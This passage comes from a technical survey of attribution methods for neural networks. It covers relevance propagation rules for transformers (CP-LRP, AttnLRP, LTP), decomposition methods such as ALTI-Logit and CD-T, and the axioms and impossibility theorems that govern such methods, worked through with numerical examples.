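A single command in the software excludes a quantity from differentiation, and ordinary gradient×input on the modified network then gives the CP-LRP scores, so the rules need no separate code. On the film reviews, this took 0.012 seconds per review, against 0.017 for plain gradient×input, because there is less to differentiate. The sums of the scores closely followed the outputs of both test networks, apart from small gaps that probably come from biases. In deletion tests, freezing the normalization factor helped more than freezing the attention weights.

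Because CP-LRP freezes the scale, its scores leave out each entry's effect on the normalization. In the two-number example, the second entry gets a score of 0.8. If we remove it, the vector becomes (3, 0), normalization turns this into (1, 0), and the output is still 2. The score counts only the 0.8 that the entry adds directly, but the entry also lengthens the vector, which shrinks the first entry's contribution by the same amount.

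Freezing the attention weights leaves out the computation that determines where a head attends. Suppose a text says that Anna lives in Paris and Ben lives in Rome, and then asks for Ben's city. The name in the question may direct a head to "Rome", but CP-LRP assigns the name no relevance for this effect. The name can receive relevance only through what it adds to the residual stream or to the values that heads copy.

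### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues wanted relevance to reach queries and keys too. This takes a rule for products and a rule for the softmax. For products they use the half-each rule from LSTMs (the half rule, for short). When attention weights $A$ multiply values $V$ to give outputs $O$, the method first divides each output's relevance among the terms of the sum and then splits each term's share in two:

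$$R(A_{ij}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{O_{ip}}\,R(O_{ip}), \qquad R(V_{jp}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{O_{ip}}\,R(O_{ip})$$

The product of queries and keys gets the same treatment. For the softmax, with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

This is what gradient×input gives for a softmax, and it does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify the loss by noting that a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. They attribute the missing relevance to a hidden bias. They see no reason for such a bias in a product, because the product of two zeros is zero.

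In the running example, the half rule gives 1.5 to the first token's value and 1.5 to its attention weight. Of the weight's 1.5, the softmax rule passes 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41 to the first attention score, and the hidden bias absorbs the other 1.09. The query and key share the 0.41 equally. They now get some relevance, but the value gets only half as much as before, and more than a third of the output is assigned to no input.

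Relevance is lost, for example, at the first token in a transformer that generates text. This token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its query and key are. The half rule still assigns half the relevance to this weight, and the softmax rule then passes on exactly zero, so half of the head's relevance disappears. The relevance of individual attention scores can also change when the same number is added to all of them, although this affects neither the weights nor the output. In the example, adding 10 to both scores changes their relevance from 0.41 and 0 to 4.16 and −3.75. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises a different objection to the half rule, proving that it can score two equivalent networks differently.

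The remaining layers use rules from feed-forward networks. Activation functions pass relevance through unchanged, and linear layers use the epsilon rule. Achtibat and colleagues add the gamma rule only in transformers for images, where they saw a lot of noise. They saw none in language models. Normalization again counts as linear, with a fixed scale. When normalization doesn't subtract the mean, this passes each entry's relevance straight through, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) does in models that process both images and text.

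AttnLRP can run as a modified gradient×input as well. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* replaces each product $ab$ by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

The value is the same, but the derivative with respect to either factor is halved, which is the half rule. The softmax needs no change. This version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original software on BERT-base, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama model. It also needs no stabilizer, because it never divides relevance by a small sum. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar shortcut on a transformer that forecasts time series, and averages the absolute scores over many examples to rank the input series. The ranking covers the whole dataset, but it doesn't show whether a series pushed the forecasts up or down.

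### Gated layers and other forms of attention

The feed-forward part of many current language models also contains a product. It computes two vectors from the same input, passes one (the gate) through an activation function, and multiplies it by the other (the content). Suppose a neuron's gate responds to a negation and its content encodes a sentiment. The half rule assigns relevance to both the negation and the sentiment, while treating the gate as a constant assigns it only to the sentiment.

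The better choice is not obvious. The all-to-signal rule did better in the arithmetic tests on LSTMs, but an LSTM's gates stay between 0 and 1. The gates in these language models have no upper limit and can be slightly negative, so it is harder to treat one factor as the signal and the other as the gate.

*HiLRP* (2026) mixes the two approaches. To cover the many forms of attention in image models with one set of rules, including forms that restrict attention to small windows or replace the softmax with something that takes less computation, it ties each rule to a mathematical operation instead of a named module. It splits relevance evenly in matrix products, as in AttnLRP, but treats gates and the denominators of softmax and normalization layers as constants. If the exponential in the softmax passes relevance through like any other activation function, the first attention score in the running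 example gets the full 1.5 instead of 0.41, and no relevance is lost to a hidden bias. However, positions compete for attention through the softmax's denominator, so treating it as a constant leaves that competition out of the explanation.

### Relevance for positions

A transformer has no information about word order unless its designers add some, commonly by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. When Ali and colleagues checked whether relevance adds up to the output, they stopped at this sum, so the word and its position shared one score. The basic rule can also split the relevance of each entry in the sum between the word and the position, in proportion to their values. If an entry of 1.2 consists of 0.9 from the word and 0.3 from the position and has a relevance of 2.4, the word gets 1.8 and the position 0.6.

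Many language models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. For example, if the query and key are both (1, 0), their dot product is 1 when the tokens share a position, 0.5 when the distance between them corresponds to a rotation of 60 degrees, and 0 at 90 degrees. Standard LRP rules assign no relevance to this effect of distance, because the rotation is a fixed linear layer for a given position and all the relevance passes through it to the query and key. CP-LRP stops at the attention weights, so it never reaches the rotation.

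*Revisiting LRP* (2025) treats each input as a pair, a token and its position, and assigns relevance to both, with separate rules for additive and rotary position encodings. This recovers positional evidence that the other rules leave out or blend into the words' scores. But the position scores are harder to display, because a heatmap can only show them by colouring the words at those positions, and adding them to the words' own scores would undo the separation.

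### From attention rollout to ALTI-Logit

The first forward methods for transformers used the attention weights. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token ends up at each position. Suppose the second token of a text gives the first a weight of 0.6 in one layer and 0.2 in the next. Rollout averages each attention matrix with the residual connection, which carries a position's own vector forward, so the weights become 0.3 and 0.1. After two layers, the first token's share of the second position is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

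Rollout takes little compute, but it leaves out most of the network, including the feed-forward layers. The first token's share would be 0.37 even if its value vectors were zero, and it would be the same for every word the model might predict. Rollout also cannot give a negative score, and Achtibat and colleagues found checkerboard patterns in its maps of images.

Goro Kobayashi and colleagues corrected the first fault in 2020. They multiplied each attention weight by the transformed value vector and used the length of the result as the token's contribution, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value scores low. A year later they included the residual connection and normalization. But a length doesn't show whether a token increased or reduced the output. If two tokens contribute 5 and −2 to an output of 3, their lengths are 5 and 2, and the second looks like a moderate contributor even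 though it reduced the output. ALTI, published by Javier Ferrando and colleagues in 2022, compares each token's vector with the block's output, so a vector that points away from the output scores zero. It then multiplies the resulting shares across layers, as rollout does.

Unlike these scores, ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, explains a particular prediction, starting from its logit. Every attention and feed-forward block adds its output to the residual stream, so the logit for a word $w$ splits exactly into one term per block, plus one for the last token's own embedding.

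An example with invented numbers shows what happens next. Suppose the logit is 5, with 3.2 from attention blocks, 1.5 from feed-forward blocks and 0.3 from the last token's embedding. With the attention weights and the normalization scale held constant, ALTI-Logit divides each attention term among the positions the block drew on. Say one position contributed 2 in the tenth layer. By then its vector is a mixture of several words. If ALTI's shares for that vector are 70 per cent "Paris" and 30 per cent "in", the two words get 1.4 and 0.6. Adding up all such terms gives the word scores:

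$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_l \tilde R_l = \text{logit}_w$$

Here $R_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $\tilde R_l$ is the contribution of the feed-forward block in layer $l$ at the last position. The feed-forward terms are not redistributed to the words, so in the example the words account for 3.5 of the logit and the blocks account for 1.5. This omission is serious if a feed-forward block supplied a fact that one of the words triggered.

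ALTI-Logit can give a word a negative score, because a position can lower the logit. But the shares it uses to trace a position back to the input are never negative, so every word mixed into a position's vector gets the same sign as that vector's contribution to the logit. If a vector raised the logit and "not" worked against the rest of it, "not" could get a small positive score or zero from that vector, but not a negative one.

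ALTI-Logit takes two forward passes. The second rebuilds the calculation from stored activations and has to match the model's architecture. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* adapts the method to Llama models but not to BERT, which would require a substantial redesign because it normalizes after each block instead of before. ALTI-Logit scores tokens, attention heads and layers, whereas LRP and AttnLRP also score single neurons. The most accurate of the three on grammar tasks varies by model family.

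### Contextual decomposition for transformers

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends CD to attention with a method called CD-T. As CD does for LSTMs, CD-T writes every vector as the sum of a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen source and a part $\gamma$ that involves anything else.

The query, key and value are linear functions of the input, so the two parts, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, go through the same weights separately. The bias is then split between them in proportion to the absolute values of the results, as in the version of CD for images. If the weights turn $\beta$ into 3 and $\gamma$ into −1, and the bias is 2, then 1.5 is added to the $\beta$ part and 0.5 to the $\gamma$ part, for totals of 4.5 and −0.5.

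The attention scores, weights and head outputs due to the source are then

$$\beta_{\text{score}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^\top\,\beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \beta_{\text{weight}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}}), \qquad \beta_{\text{head}} = \beta_{\text{weight}}\,\beta_{\text{value}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. At each step, $\gamma$ is whatever remains when we subtract $\beta$ from the true activation. For the softmax, for example,

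$$\gamma_{\text{weight}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}} + \gamma_{\text{score}}) - \beta_{\text{weight}}$$

In a model that generates text, both softmaxes leave out later positions. The head's output then passes through one more linear layer, where the bias is again split by size. Because $\gamma$ is always a remainder, the two parts add up exactly. Hsu and colleagues say that their equations involve no approximation. This is true of the sum, but an exact sum does not guarantee that each contribution is in the right part, as was also the case for LSTMs.

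This matters most at the softmax. Suppose the source supplies the whole value of 4 in the running example but nothing in the query or the keys. Its attention scores are then both 0, so the softmax gives weights of 0.5 each. CD-T therefore assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the source and leaves 1 in $\gamma$. CP-LRP assigns 3 to the same value, and AttnLRP assigns 1.5.

The source's part shrinks as the number of positions grows. If the head chose among 100 positions and still gave this token a weight of 0.75, the softmax of 100 zeros would be 0.01 for each, and the source would get only 0.04 of the 3. This case is not unusual. When the source is a component at one position and the head reads from another, the query usually comes from outside the source, so the source's part of the attention scores is zero even if it affected the key. CD-T score sizes are therefore hard to compare between short and long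 texts, although a ranking of components within one text may be less affected. A source that supplies only the query gets nothing from the head, since its part of the value is zero.

CD-T also needs a starting split. The original CD takes the embeddings of the chosen words as $\beta$. Hsu and colleagues are trying to find circuits, so they mostly want to know how one component inside the network, such as an attention head at a particular position, affects another. A head may add nearly the same large vector to the residual stream for every input, and that vector could strongly affect the logit even if it is unrelated to the task.

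So they usually set $\gamma$ to the head's mean activation over some set of inputs and $\beta$ to the deviation from that mean. If an entry averages 10 and is 12 on the current input, its $\beta$ starts at 2. This matches the common practice of disabling a component by replacing its output with its mean, which also keeps the constant part.

The mean depends on which inputs are averaged, and Hsu and colleagues say that the right split can depend on the task. Suppose the task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". If the mean comes from sentences with the same structure but different names, the deviation mostly contains information about which names occur. If it comes from ordinary web text, the deviation also contains whatever the head does for all sentences about giving. Choosing which inputs to average is another form of the baseline problem, applied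 to activations inside the network instead of to the input.

### DePass and Layer-wise Target Propagation

CD-T recomputes the softmax for the chosen part alone, whereas DePass, which Xiangyu Hong and colleagues introduced in 2025, freezes all nonlinear operations. According to *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), DePass writes each hidden vector as a sum of contributions, one per component of interest, and carries these forward through the network with the original activations held fixed. A component's score is the dot product of its contribution at the end of the network and the target word's output weights.

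The amount of computation grows with the number of components because each one needs its own set of vectors. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has about 14,000 feed-forward neurons in each layer, so the work has to be done in batches, with a new pass for each batch.

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) avoids this by moving the target instead of the components. Once we freeze a network's nonlinear parts, what remains between a component $x$ and the output is a linear map $M$. The component's contribution to a logit with output weights $t$ is

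$$(Mx)^\top t = x^\top (M^\top t)$$

The left side requires computing $Mx$ separately for every component. On the right, $M^\top t$ is the same for all components at a given point in the network, so one backward pass is enough. Suppose the remaining layers multiply each component by 0.5 and the output weight is 4. Components of 2 and 5 then contribute 4 and 10. A forward method passes each component through the remaining layers, while LTP computes 0.5 × 4 = 2 once and multiplies it by each component. Jantsch and colleagues describe the backward step as inverting the network's blocks, but their formulas use transposed weights, as here, not inverses.

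Because of the residual connections, the target at each layer is the target from above plus what comes back through the blocks:

$$t_{\text{mid}} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{FF}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{attention}}(t_{\text{mid}})$$

In a gated feed-forward layer, $g_{\text{FF}}$ has two routes. Each holds either the gate or the content constant and goes back through the other. The route through the gate replaces the activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. Each route alone accounts for the whole product, so LTP gives them weights that sum to 1. Attention has three routes, through the value, the query and the key, and their weights also sum to 1. For the query and key routes, LTP treats the softmax as AttnLRP does.

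LTP's default weights are 0.5 each for the gate and the content, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for the value, query and key. AttnLRP produces the same shares by splitting every product in half, and its rules for activation functions and normalization also match. Based on the published formulas, default LTP should give nearly the same scores as AttnLRP, with differences only in details such as stabilizers. Giving the value a weight of 1 and the query and key 0 reproduces CP-LRP's rule for attention. LTP adds the choice of weights between these two settings, and it interprets the backward pass as a target vector that can be compared with any component. Jantsch and colleagues report high scores in deletion tests, but they do not list AttnLRP among the methods they compare.

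They also varied the weights on a dataset of 1,000 factual statements. Scores for input tokens were most faithful when the content routes had 50 to 70 per cent of the weight. Scores for heads and neurons were best at about 20 per cent, with most of the weight on gates, queries and keys. The equal split is a compromise, so a user who needs only one kind of score could do better with other weights.

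LTP is much faster than DePass and activation patching on long inputs. On a reading-comprehension dataset with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LTP took 129 seconds, DePass 5,452 and activation patching 5,371, with similar peak memory. On the short factual statements, the difference was only threefold.

LTP inherits AttnLRP's losses at the softmax. Jantsch and colleagues measured them on 200 of the factual statements and found that biases absorb about 2.3 per cent of the relevance in each layer, which they call a small proportion. Over the 32 layers of the model they use for most of their tests, this adds up to 74 per cent. That agrees with the gap they measured at the input between the sum of the scores and the logit, which was 0.73, apparently as a fraction of the logit. So the input scores account for only about a quarter of the logit. For gradient×input the gap was 1.01, about what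 it would be if the scores summed to zero.

The method also explains logits rather than probabilities. If a head makes the target word more likely only by lowering the logits of competing words, LTP misses it because the target's own logit doesn't change. Propagating back through the final softmax would capture such heads, but when a model is very confident, the derivatives there are close to zero and carry little information. Explaining the difference between two logits would capture the suppression of one specified competing word. Jantsch and colleagues also warn that LTP may be less faithful where components work mainly in combination, because it freezes one factor at a time.

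### The methods side by side

The table lists the main methods. A contrasting input is a second input, or a set of inputs, that the method needs for comparison. The compute listed is for one target output.

| Method | Direction | Softmax in attention | Feed-forward layers | Cost | Contrasting input | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | Backward | Weights constant | Activation functions pass relevance unchanged | One forward and one backward pass | No | Yes |
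| AttnLRP | Backward | Same as gradient×input, with part lost to a hidden bias | As CP-LRP, with half to each factor at gates | One forward and one backward pass | No | Yes |
| Attention rollout | Forward | Weights serve as the scores | Ignored | One forward pass | No | No |
| ALTI | Forward | Weights constant | Ignored | One forward pass | No | No |
| ALTI-Logit | Forward | Weights constant | Contribution stays with the layer | Two forward passes | No | Yes |
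| CD-T | Forward | Recomputed for the chosen part alone | Split by earlier CD rules | One pass per chosen source | Usually a set of inputs for the mean | Yes |
| DePass | Forward | Frozen | Frozen | Grows with the number of components | No | Yes |
| LTP | Backward | As AttnLRP, with adjustable weights | Adjustable weights for gate and content | One forward and one backward pass | No | Yes |

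## What can be proved about attribution methods

Proofs about attribution methods do not require knowing the correct scores. Some show whether a method satisfies an axiom for every network and input. Others show what a user can learn from scores that satisfy the axioms.

### The main axioms

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the output from the baseline:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

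Linearity means that if a network's output is $2f + 3g$, where $f$ and $g$ are the outputs of two other networks, each input's score must be twice its score for $f$ plus three times its score for $g$.

Sundararajan and colleagues split sensitivity into two parts. Part (a) requires that if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Part (b) requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. Completeness implies part (a) if unchanged features score zero, because the changed feature's score must then equal the whole change in output.

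Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical scores for any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. In the table, "no" means that the method violates the axiom for at least one network.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
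| Gradient | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient×input, and basic LRP on ReLU networks | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SHAP (exact Shapley values) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LRP, positive-weights rule in hidden layers | No | Yes, with the basic rule at the output | No | No | No |
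| CD for images, one input at a time | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these entries differ from those of Sarpong and Commey. They count LRP as complete because it conserves relevance, but part of that relevance can go to biases, and in the alarm example all of it did. They also limit the equality of LRP and gradient×input to networks without biases, but the equality also holds with biases if each bias keeps its own share of the relevance.

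Their comparison does not include CD. The LSTM version of CD satisfies linearity because it leaves out the output bias and handles each memory entry separately. But its word scores do not add up to the output, and it violates sensitivity (a) because a word that only opens a gate for another word scores zero.

### How much the axioms settle

IG is one of the path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance together, citing a theorem by Eric Friedman from economic research on cost sharing.

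They prefer the straight path because it treats interchangeable inputs alike. For $y = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight path gives each input half the credit. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, because the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to rise. For any other path that isn't straight, they construct a function on which the path gives interchangeable inputs unequal credit.

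*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) divides the case for IG into three claims: IG satisfies the axioms, other established methods each fail at least one, and only path methods can satisfy them all. The last claim needs qualification because averages over several paths also satisfy the axioms. Averaging the two orders in the product example also gives each input one half, and averaging over all orders in general gives Shapley values. The axioms therefore allow both IG and Shapley values, although the two give different attributions for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Shapley values have their own uniqueness theorem, based on different axioms.

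Deng and colleagues show what choice remains by writing one formula for each of seven families of methods. For methods that remove inputs, the formula is

$$a_i = \sum_S w_S\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is a set of other inputs that are present, $F(S)$ is the output with only those inputs present, and $w_S$ is a weight. A smoke detector adds 1 to the alarm's output if the other detector is silent and 0 if it has already gone off. Occlusion puts all the weight on the second case and scores 0, while Shapley values weight the cases equally and score one half. Putting all the weight on the first case would give 1. The three plausible answers to the alarm example are therefore three choices of weights in the same formula.

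Deng and colleagues point out that the epsilon rule of LRP, gradient×input, DeepLIFT and IG can all be written as modified gradients. The methods differ in the slope they use for each nonlinear step, and some of these choices make the scores depend on how the network is built.

### One function, two networks

The alarm's function has at least two forms, with $s = x_1 + x_2$:

$$\min(1, s) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s) = s - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$$

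We can apply LRP to both forms at (1, 1), using the basic rule at the output and the positive-weights rule in the hidden layer. The first form again gives (0, 0), because its hidden unit is 0.

The second form needs two hidden units, one equal to $s$ and one equal to $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$. For nonnegative inputs, the first can be a ReLU too. Their values are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. The basic rule assigns them relevances of 2 and −1. The positive-weights rule splits the 2 into 1 for each detector. It ignores the second unit's negative bias and splits the −1 into −0.5 for each. The detectors now score (0.5, 0.5), although the alarm behaves exactly as before.

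If the basic rule is used throughout, the second unit's bias counts, and each detector gets 1 − 1 = 0 in this form too. This matches gradient×input, which gives the same result for both forms.

DeepLIFT gives (0.5, 0.5) for both forms of the alarm, but Sundararajan and colleagues found a pair of networks on which it fails:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

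The networks differ only in where they subtract 1, which doesn't affect the output because both give 0 whenever $x_1$ is below 1. At (3, 1), both give 1. The table shows the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at that point, with a baseline of (0, 0) for the methods that need one.

| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input and basic LRP | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients and Shapley values | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
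| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| CD for images | 2.25, 0 | 2, 0 |

In $f$, the value inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 at the baseline to 1, while the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore uses an average slope of one half, which halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In $g$, the inner ReLU reduces the contribution of $x_1$ to 2, and the outer slope is 1. Ordinary derivatives avoid this problem because the chain rule gives the same total derivative however the steps are arranged. CD's attributions differ because it divides the bias of −1 between the two inputs in $f$ but assigns the whole bias to $x_1$ in $g$.

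Sundararajan and colleagues report the same scores for LRP as for DeepLIFT. These scores match a version of LRP that gives biases no share of the relevance, so the example is not evidence against the basic LRP rule.

The pair also shows that DeepLIFT violates sensitivity (b). The network $f - g$ always outputs 0 and depends on neither input, but by linearity DeepLIFT gives the inputs scores of −0.5 and 0.5. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT as satisfying that axiom. They also list its Rescale rule as implementation-invariant in one table and only conditionally so in another. The pair is a counterexample to the unconditional claim.

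### Explaining the computation rather than the function

LRP's defenders could reply that it is supposed to explain how a network computes its output, and that two networks can compute the same output in different ways. The first form of the alarm has a unit that stays on while both detectors are off, whereas the second adds the detectors' signals and subtracts the excess. Someone studying circuits would want an explanation that distinguishes these two computations.

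But LRP's scores do not describe the first computation well either. If we reset its hidden unit to the baseline value of 1, the output falls from 1 to 0. The detectors' entire effect passes through that unit, yet LRP gives it no relevance.

LRP's users also do not consistently try to explain the computation itself. They usually merge batch normalization into a neighbouring linear layer before running LRP, because the scores would otherwise depend on whether the two were separate. Merging them makes sense if the separation is an accident of implementation, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that such differences belong in the explanation.

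The defence is stronger when the question is about a network's internal components, which implementation invariance does not address. When the question is only which inputs affect a decision, Sundararajan and colleagues have a good reply. Training can reach different weights that compute the same function, for example from a different random start, and the difference in weights should not change the explanation.

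### Products and the softmax in transformers

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* extends the objection to AttnLRP's half rule for products. Its proof uses $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the half rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which is then split into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If the network first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, and IG with a zero baseline gives each input 8.

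The researchers then tested a small attention network without a softmax, trained on 14-by-14-pixel images of handwritten digits. Such a network can multiply queries, keys and values in either order and get the same result. With the same weights, AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, while IG's had a correlation of 1.

Although IG was invariant, its correlation with the leave-one-out scores was −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP on the two versions. The experiment does not directly show that AttnLRP is inconsistent on ordinary transformers, because standard attention has a softmax between the two products that prevents this regrouping.

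The paper's other experiment compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and so propagates no relevance through the softmax. The researchers doubted AttnLRP's softmax rule because it relies on a local slope. If several attention scores are large but similar, the weights look nearly uniform, and the slope may miss the large effect of removing a token entirely.

The experiments used BERT-base on film reviews, with short excerpts from SST and full reviews from IMDB. A token's leave-one-out score is the change in the logit when that token alone is masked. The deletion gap compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first, and a larger gap is better.

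| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. The researchers conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. However, CP-LRP also gives the values all of the relevance instead of half, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

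They also switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some of the 12 layers. On SST, switching the last six raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly more than switching all 12. On IMDB, switching the first seven raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, while switching only the last two lowered it to 0.20. The researchers conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers, but the IMDB results do not fit this conclusion well.

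It is also unclear how closely a method should match leave-one-out. Both LRP variants had a larger deletion gap than leave-one-out, by a factor of two on IMDB. Part of that difference may arise because the IMDB test deletes 16 tokens at a time, while leave-one-out scores each token alone and so gives low scores to redundant words. The researchers suggest that treating a whole attention block as one step in the backward pass might reduce both problems, but they have not tested this.

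### What complete and linear scores cannot show

A method can satisfy every axiom in the table and still be useless for a practical question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how a model's output would change if one feature changed by at most $\delta$. A loan applicant might ask whether to raise or lower some figure, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

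They treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature near its current value, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping it, over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity, in this statistical sense, is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it, over all models for which the alternative is true. For any complete and linear method, including IG and SHAP, they prove that

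$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based on the scores can beat guessing in the worst case.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

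A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the feature is 1 and the baseline is 0. Any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f(z) = z$, the score is 1, and raising the feature raises the output. A second model's output rises from 0 to 1.1 as $z$ goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. Its output at $z = 1$ is also 1, so the feature gets the same score even though raising it lowers the output.

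We can also keep the rising model unchanged near the input but alter it near the baseline so that $f(0) = 1$. The score drops to 0, although the output near the input still responds to the feature in the same way. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because when a model sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The scores alone do not support that conclusion.

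The theorem shows that satisfying both of the properties it considers does not guarantee that a method answers questions about local behaviour. IG and SHAP satisfy both, which contradicts Sarpong and Commey's description of the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once.

It also doesn't rule out using the scores to divide up the output. In the one-feature example, the output changed by 1 from the baseline in both the rising and the falling model, so a score of 1 is correct for both. The problem arises when someone reads that score as a prediction of how a further change in the feature would affect the output.

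Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them, and they distinguish the rising model from the falling one. The same is true of basic LRP on ReLU networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably detect whether a feature matters for small enough changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at the input and steep just beside it. No single distance works for every differentiable function, although their proposition is worded as if one did.

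Restricting the set of models can also avoid the theorem. If the model is known to be linear, the scores determine its slopes, but simplicity alone is not enough. For $f(z) = az^2 - z$ at $z = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, a complete method gives a score of $0.36a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for models of this kind at 25 to 50 per cent, which holds when the baseline averages zero, as it does here.

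Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proved that no complete method for piecewise linear models can have scores that depend only on the model's weights within each linear region. In the alarm example, the slopes below saturation are always (1, 1), but the scores have to add up to $x_1 + x_2$, which varies. Hidde Fokkema and colleagues proved that continuous scores can point in a bad direction near a decision boundary, where the recommended direction should switch abruptly.

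### Experiments and direct queries

A worst-case theorem may not reflect how trained networks behave in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit applications, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). They trained ten networks per dataset and used 20 test examples. For each tested feature, they made 20 copies of the example with that feature shifted by up to 10 per cent of its full range. The networks' outputs on these copies showed whether raising the feature helped and whether the output was sensitive to it.

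SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

The test for whether to raise or lower a feature is somewhat unfair to IG and SHAP, because it counts a positive score as a recommendation to raise the feature and a negative score as a recommendation to lower it. In the linear model $y = 2z$, with a baseline at the mean of 0, an input of −1 gets a score of −2, which counts as a recommendation to lower the feature even though raising it increases the output. Measuring from the feature's minimum avoids this, because the input is then never below the baseline. This may explain part of the finding that IG generally did better with a minimum baseline than with a zero one,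 but it doesn't explain the poor results of gradients on images.

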